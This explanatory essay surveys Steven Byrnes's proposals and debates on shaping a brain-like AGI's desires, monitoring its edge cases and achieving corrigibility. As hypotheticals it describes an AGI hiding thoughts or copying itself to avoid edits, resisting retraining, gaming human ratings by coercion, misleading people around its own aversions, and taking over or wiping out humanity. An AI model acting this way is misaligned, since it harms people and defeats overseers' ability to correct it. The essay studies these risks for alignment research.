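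The first-person problem applies to "I am being helpful". To find the right neurons, researchers would have to identify when the AGI was being sincerely helpful, and its actions would not show whether it was sincere. "Human flourishing" avoids this difficulty but lacks the protection that made Byrnes want first-person preferences. It is a goal about the state of the world, so the AGI would have a reason to take control if that seemed the best way to achieve it.

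The edit also has to come at the right time. The AGI must understand human flourishing before programmers can make it want human flourishing. If they wait too long, it may also understand what they are about to do, and respond by hiding its thoughts or making backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes the AGI will understand flourishing long before it is able and willing to resist, giving programmers time to act. They could try to extend that time by isolating the AGI from the outside world, or by having it learn at first only by passive prediction. He thinks the problem is solvable, but nobody knows how much time programmers would have, and an AGI that learns about flourishing from human writing would probably also learn about people's plans for controlling AGIs.

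If programmers set the valence of everything except human flourishing to zero, so that nothing competes with it, the AGI would have no direct desire to recharge its battery. A perfect planner could work out each time that recharging ultimately serves human flourishing, but Byrnes thinks a real AGI would need shortcuts. The brain provides them by giving some valence to whatever repeatedly helps a person get something they value. For example, someone who finds to-do lists helpful may start to enjoy keeping them. Byrnes would let the AGI's old valences fade while it acquired new ones in this way.

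But nothing in the source code would distinguish these useful habits from the goal they serve. On reflection, the AGI might decide that it cared more about some of them than about people. Byrnes replies that a means gets less valence than its end, so flourishing should keep the highest valence, and that he only needs it not to be "crushed entirely". The weights make this less reassuring, because a plan that brings mostly sub-goals to mind can score well even if it involves little thought of flourishing. In 2025 he suggested patching the learning algorithm so that the desire for flourishing could never fade and no other desire could become comparably strong.

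Byrnes considers Wentworth's *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) closely related to his plan, and also points to Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). He and Wentworth disagree mainly about an AGI's internal structure. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate because programmers will have written the code that way, whereas Wentworth expects a single learned structure that contains both. In that case, researchers would have to find the AGI's desires before they could change them. Byrnes is more pessimistic than Wentworth about the approach, and has become more so since 2023.

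### Whether to freeze or keep updating

Every version of the proposal requires programmers to decide how long training should keep shaping what the AGI wants. If the shaping continues indefinitely, the AGI's desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its flaws, which Byrnes calls "over-sculpting". For example, an AGI whose reward depends partly on human feedback might eventually kidnap people's families to force them to give good ratings. If the shaping stops early, the AGI is left with desires based on whatever it understood at the time, which he calls "under-sculpting". The 2023 plan is an extreme case of under-sculpting because a single edit does nearly all the shaping.

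Byrnes doesn't think stopping training partway through will work for honesty. Statisticians often stop training a model early because it tends to learn the real pattern in the data before the noise. But Byrnes expects the AGI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns honesty, because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them and the AGI can learn directly from that reaction. There may never be a point when it has learned plain honesty and nothing worse.

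Byrnes bases a more selective training method on human compassion. He thinks the brain has a predictor, much like a Thought Assessor, that detects when someone is thinking about a person. It learns only when a face, a voice or a touch shows that somebody is there. Otherwise, it keeps working but doesn't learn, so people don't gradually unlearn compassion by getting away with things that hurt absent friends. An honesty assessor that learned only during labelled sessions would work similarly.

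In 2026 Byrnes decided that he had overemphasized pausing the updates. Pausing them does not by itself make anyone kind. It can also preserve a phobia, because someone who panics at the thought of spiders gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless. Kindness depends more on tying the reward to the right thing, such as whether one believes that others are happy. Pausing updates at the right times does not correct an assessor that learned from bad labels.

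The AGI may also try to stop further training from changing its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes, and an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or alter its own code to prevent the change. This would be good if its desires were already good, but if they were bad, it would have a reason to avoid the labelled videos that might correct them.

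In his 2026 notes, Byrnes restates the choice of whether to keep training the Thought Assessors as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", where the visceral reactions are the assessors' outputs. Suppose some system labels thoughts as honest or dishonest. If the assessors keep learning from new labels, the AGI will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving technology it has invented, in which the labels no longer match what people meant by honesty. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable when someone optimises for it. But if the assessors stop learning, the AGI's understanding will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Using interpretability to find and label the concepts leads to the same choice.

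Byrnes describes ruling out one approach after another for one of these two reasons, until he felt he had an argument against any solution. He rejects that conclusion because people would face the same dilemma over their own values even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he leans towards continued updating, since human values already develop that way and he expects an AGI to use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

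The human precedent is only partly reassuring. People revise their values among others of roughly equal power, who can object when a revision goes wrong. An AGI that kept learning from human labels would depend on people who might understand its plans much less than it did.

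## When the learned concepts meet unfamiliar situations

### Why wanting human flourishing may not be enough

Byrnes thinks the result could be a catastrophe even if the training works and the AGI wants human flourishing, whether it learned this from labelled videos or programmers set the valence by hand. "Human flourishing" in the AGI's world-model is a fuzzy bundle of associations learned from the world as it was at the time. No possible future matches the whole bundle perfectly, so a very powerful AGI would aim for the one that matches best, and nobody knows what that future looks like.

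Byrnes gives some examples he calls random. The AGI might take over the world and stop human society from ever changing again, because any change would make the match to human flourishing worse. It might wipe out humanity and run an endless modified version of The Sims, a video game about simulated households. He expects The Sims to match human flourishing poorly, but it could still match better than anything the AGI could achieve with real people. Or the AGI's concepts might drift as it learned more, until a frozen assessor responded to something unrelated and the AGI filled the galaxy with paperclips.

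Some invented numbers show how the simulation could score higher than any outcome with actual humans. Suppose the concept consists of four equally weighted associations: people are healthy, they are cheerful, they have friends, and they are real. The best the AGI can achieve with actual humans scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, a total of 2.8. The simulation scores 1, 1, 0.9 and 0, a total of 2.9. Most people would say that a world with nobody in it can't be flourishing at all, but here the lack of real people lowers the total by only one point out of four. A minimum score for "they are real", like the floors on the safety scores, would rule this simulation out, but programmers would have to think of it beforehand and decide what counts as a real person.

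That decision gets harder as the world changes. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to situations unlike those it was learned from. He appears optimistic that it can work, but Byrnes is less so, because nothing in the world settles what human flourishing "really" is. Byrnes asks what flourishing would mean in a future of brain-computer hybrids and superintelligent octopuses, where nothing would correct an assessor that guessed wrong.

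### Why such concepts seem safer than they are

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls it a perceptual illusion to assume that a clever machine would see that The Sims is not human flourishing. The assumption is tempting because most people would easily see this themselves.

Byrnes's argument starts from words that both describe a thing and express approval or disapproval of it. For example, someone might say that a cook "seasoned" a dish with salt but "contaminated" it with nutmeg. "Human flourishing" is largely a term of this kind, a near-synonym for "good". When people judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consider it from several angles, notice how they feel each time, and say yes if it seems good overall. The concept appears to extend well to new cases because people are consulting their own moral reactions. The same is true of "helpfulness",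 "human values" and "following norms".

An AGI without human social instincts has no such reactions to consult, only its learned associations, which may conflict in a new situation. Byrnes's example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by helping and conflicts with the rest. A person would keep thinking until they had a view, but an AGI's response would depend on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old, confused concept with new ones that start at neutral valence, and so become indifferent to the people involved.

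One commenter on the post doubted that AGI would lack these reactions. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that come from human writing and later training. The commenter also thought that much of the morality that matters comes from culture. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering without objecting, so innate compassion cannot have been enough. Concern for all sentient beings spread partly because people reasoned their way to it and then came to feel it. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by something with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human. Another commenter guessed that, after a day's reflection, Byrnes's moral judgements would be closer to Claude's than to most people's.

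Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who posts as beren, has made a similar argument elsewhere. He thinks language models already have a good understanding of human values as people express them in words, and that training makes their answers fit those values even in cases the models are very unlikely to have seen.

Byrnes anticipated part of this in a footnote to his post. Language models can judge whether an odd science-fiction scenario counts as flourishing, but he says such scenarios aren't new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He adds that truly new situations do exist, just as today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. The first commenter used the same example against him, arguing that an ancient Egyptian would probably find modern morality appalling, so it isn't clear that people extend their values well either.

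Replying to the comments, Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong" and said he might write more about it. He agreed that today's language models are basically fine, but credited this to imitation. He also traced culture back to innate drives. He argued that nobody has founded a moral movement about whether trees should have an even number of leaves, because moral movements draw on compassion, spite or indignation.

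The comments weaken the claim that a machine needs human instincts to judge new cases as people would. A brain-like AGI that had read everything people have written about morality could probably predict people's moral judgments as well as Claude can, but it would not necessarily care about them. Its reward would come from an assessor trained on labelled videos, and the assessor might respond to smiling faces and village festivals even when the AGI knew that people would be horrified.

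An AGI's judgements might also differ from human ones without being dangerous. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith compares such an AGI to image classifiers. Doctored pictures that would never fool a person can fool a classifier, yet classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. He thinks the same may be true of machines with alien motivations. The comparison is less reassuring for an AGI whose search for high scores tends to find its assessors' errors.

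Researchers disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AGI that goes wrong gradually, or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes expects a blatant failure, partly because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would dispel. He admits this is "a vibe" without much argument behind it.

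### Noticing an edge case

Programmers might not need to foresee every strange situation if they could tell from the AGI's thoughts when its concepts no longer fit the situation it was in. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitoring program could detect this. The program would only have to recognise that the AGI had reached an edge case, which is much easier than understanding the case.

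He suggests four warning signs. Suppose the AGI is considering whether to copy a dying supervisor's mind onto a computer (the example is not his):

- An assessor is uncertain. It produces a range of possible scores rather than a single number, and the range for "this plan leads to flourishing" becomes very wide.
- Assessors disagree in new ways. "I am being helpful" and "nobody gets hurt" have usually risen and fallen together, but now one is high and the other low.
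- The AGI is torn. Its reward prediction error, the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it expected, turns positive when it thinks of her living on and negative when it thinks of her body dying.
- The AGI is confused. Its world-model settles on an interpretation that it would normally consider extremely unlikely.

All four detect some form of hesitation, so an AGI that confidently classified The Sims as flourishing would trigger none of them. The monitor would therefore work best when the AGI's concepts conflict, as in the case of the dying supervisor, and worst when they all lead to the same wrong answer.

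### Refusing, halting or asking

Byrnes doesn't know what the AGI should do once the monitor detects an edge case. The simplest option is for the code to make the valence of the current thought negative whenever the monitor fires, so the AGI drops the plan. Millidge suggests a more gradual form of caution, in which an AI tracks its uncertainty about outcomes and values and chooses a conservative plan instead of the one with the highest expected score.

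A cautious AGI may find every plan too risky and do nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous unless the AGI is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as a burning aeroplane. A first-generation AGI that sometimes froze could still invent useful technology, including safer AGIs. But if it always froze, its programmers would presumably lower its caution gradually until it did something useful, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough to keep people safe.

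It would be better if the AGI could learn more about the uncertain case and stay cautious in the meantime. In one version, the monitor shuts the AGI down and prints its neural activity and the assessors' scores. Programmers work out what it was thinking about and set the valence themselves, and the AGI resumes with a definite answer. Byrnes calls this example slightly silly. He expects edge cases to come up too often for people to keep up with, even if they had the tools to read the printout. A programmer can look at a picture that confused an image classifier, but an AGI's thoughts are much harder to read.

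People can explain unfamiliar thoughts to one another, but it takes their whole intelligence. They guess what the listener already knows, choose their words accordingly and try again when the listener looks puzzled. Byrnes therefore considers an AGI that wants to ask its supervisor about edge cases. Someone who sincerely wants to help a friend will check what the friend meant without needing an alarm. An AGI with the same attitude could get better at spotting edge cases and learn how often its supervisor wanted to hear about them.

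However, "ask when unsure" is also a learned concept with its own edge cases. The supervisor might be drunk, confused or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question. Byrnes wanted a system for handling edge cases because the AGI's motivation might be wrong, but this one depends on that same motivation.

### Would a helpful AGI correct itself?

This may not matter if an AGI that starts out roughly helpful will make itself more so. Researchers call an AGI "corrigible" if it helps people correct it and doesn't resist being shut down. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano argued that such an AGI would want to fix flaws in its own preferences, because its supervisor would want it to. Programmers would then only need to get its preferences roughly right, since there would be "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

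Byrnes rejected this argument in 2020. The repairs depend on the AGI's idea of what it means for a person to want something, its understanding of how people communicate, and its inclination to monitor itself. If any of these drifted, he doubts that the AGI would correct it. For example, an AGI that came to equate what people want with what they say when they are in a good mood would check its preferences by asking cheerful people, and it would find nothing wrong.

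Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, is strongly pessimistic. He argues that a powerful AGI will have consequentialist preferences, meaning preferences about how the future turns out, and that these give it a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. Byrnes agrees that a powerful AGI needs some preferences of this kind, but he replied in 2021 that it could have other kinds too. For example, an AGI might want a better solar cell and also want its supervisor to stay in charge while it works on one. He thinks such a mixture could be stable. A preference for being helpful might develop into this kind of mixture.

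A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that this kind of mixture would survive in a very intelligent AGI. Someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage may decide to wear a mask. Their dislike gives them no reason to reject the mask, because they dislike what they smell at the moment and have no aim of keeping that dislike active. Similarly, an AGI with long-term goals and an aversion to misleading people might look for plans that mislead people without triggering the aversion.

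Byrnes has since grown more worried about this. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he considers an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their norms. It might gradually shift the norms, without breaking any of them, until they permitted a world where people are drugged into bliss. He isn't sure this would happen, but he fears that the desire for an outcome would eventually override the desire to respect norms.

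He also doubts that "helpful" and "corrigible" have a precise meaning that programmers could aim for. Both require an AGI to inform people without manipulating them, and Byrnes thinks people draw this distinction by asking whose free will a decision came from. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the act seems to be Bob's. But an AGI that understood people very well would see causes behind every human choice, including those made after honest advice, so the distinction might have little influence on its plans. People already call their own influence on others "inspiration" or "counsel", and an AGI could do the same.

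One solution would be to build an AGI that doesn't care what people conclude from the information it gives them. Byrnes rejects this because he wants AGI to explain difficult new ideas, and he doesn't think anyone can do that without caring whether the listener understands.

In the comments, John Wentworth argued that a precise notion of corrigibility probably exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on a small problem could take over the other parts, the whole system would keep losing track of what it was doing. Any working AGI must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and people might be able to use the same method between an AGI and its supervisor.

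Byrnes and Wentworth discussed someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. A hot dryer would dry it in time but ruin it. Byrnes said the person rejects the dryer because looking nice is still at the back of their mind. Wentworth replied that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn. The only lesson he drew was the obvious one that an AGI should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind. Wentworth called his own argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it implies that a solution exists without identifying it. The person's case also differs from the AGI's because one set of rewards trains all the parts of a brain, while an AGI and its supervisor have separate rewards.

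### Can anyone prove what an AGI wants?

The assessors give programmers a view of the AGI's world-model, but Byrnes worries that this view is small, foggy and distorted. Ideally, researchers would examine the world-model itself and prove a theorem of the form "given this world-model and these assessors, the AGI is definitely motivated to be honest". He thinks they probably can't. Much of the difficulty is in stating the theorem, because someone would have to define honesty exactly and identify which parts of an unlabelled, constantly changing model represent it. He still sketches two approaches.

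One approach is to develop an unambiguous language for the things in the world. Researchers would start from the fact that the world is a three-dimensional space containing objects, define those objects exactly, and either translate the AGI's world-model into those terms or force the model to use them from the beginning. A commenter who favours the second option said it would stop an AGI from confusing happiness with pictures of happy people. Programmers could also define a solar panel's efficiency by how much power it would produce under standard sunlight. The commenter conceded that honesty might be impossible to define precisely, and that such an AGI would probably not regard an uploaded mind as a person unless someone programmed it to. Byrnes is sceptical because honesty, and even "daytime", are hard to describe as arrangements of objects in space.

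Byrnes had tentatively described Wentworth's research as an attempt at this, but Wentworth corrected him. Wentworth is looking for an unambiguous language, but its "objects" don't need to have a particular location. In his view, a concept is natural when many parts of the world carry the same information. If it is bright outside someone's house, it is almost certainly bright outside their office too, and "daytime" is the name for what all those measurements have in common. This answers Byrnes's objection about daytime but may not answer the one about honesty, for which Wentworth offered no comparable set of measurements.

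The other approach starts with a world-model that people can already read, such as Cyc, the hand-entered database that Byrnes also suggested as a source of labels. This model would include honesty and daytime from the start, and researchers would try to match its entries to parts of the AGI's world-model. Byrnes expects a fuzzy match at best, with groups of entries matching groups of parts and some items on each side matching nothing. His "faintest glimmer of hope" comes from programs that learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences, which is possible because the languages have similar internal structure. Two world-models with similar structure might likewise describe the same things. He knows of nobody working on the idea, possibly because it is "stupid and doomed" or because there is no good, open model of this kind to experiment on.

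Both approaches also have to deal with unfamiliar futures. An AGI deciding whether to deploy a new technology has to evaluate the world that the technology would create, and that world may contain things nobody yet has a concept for. Byrnes therefore thinks that exact definitions would have to work in every future the AGI could bring about, not just in today's world, and he doubts that anyone can find such definitions for the things people care about.

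Wentworth expects new concepts to be of the same kind as existing ones. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but would understand it when they saw it. An AGI could therefore work out how people would value something new by modelling how they would reason about it.

Byrnes answered with the example of an "em", a human mind running on a computer. If a stranger knocked on his door and asked permission to create ems, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him care. An AGI that did all this would need human-like drives, which would make it a Social-instinct AGI. Wentworth replied that the AGI would only need to model those drives. To Byrnes, this sounded like writing a Social-instinct AGI and calling it a subroutine. The outer AGI would be unnecessary if the subroutine never wanted anything bad, and might not notice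 if it did.

Wentworth wanted to keep human values separate from human reasoning because people with good values can still reason badly. Someone who wants a cheap fusion generator for their garage might never think to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. Their values are fine, but an AGI that copied their reasoning along with their values would miss the danger too. Wentworth expects, though not confidently, that whatever produces human values can be separated from the rest of human thought. Byrnes thought better training for inventors would help with such oversights, and pointed out that no AI will be omniscient either. They never settled the disagreement, and in 2025 Byrnes wrote that they had been "talking past each other". He still considers future worlds a blind spot in this line of research. He knows of no concept that would stay exact in any future an AGI could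 create, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and also help society withstand other, hostile AGIs.
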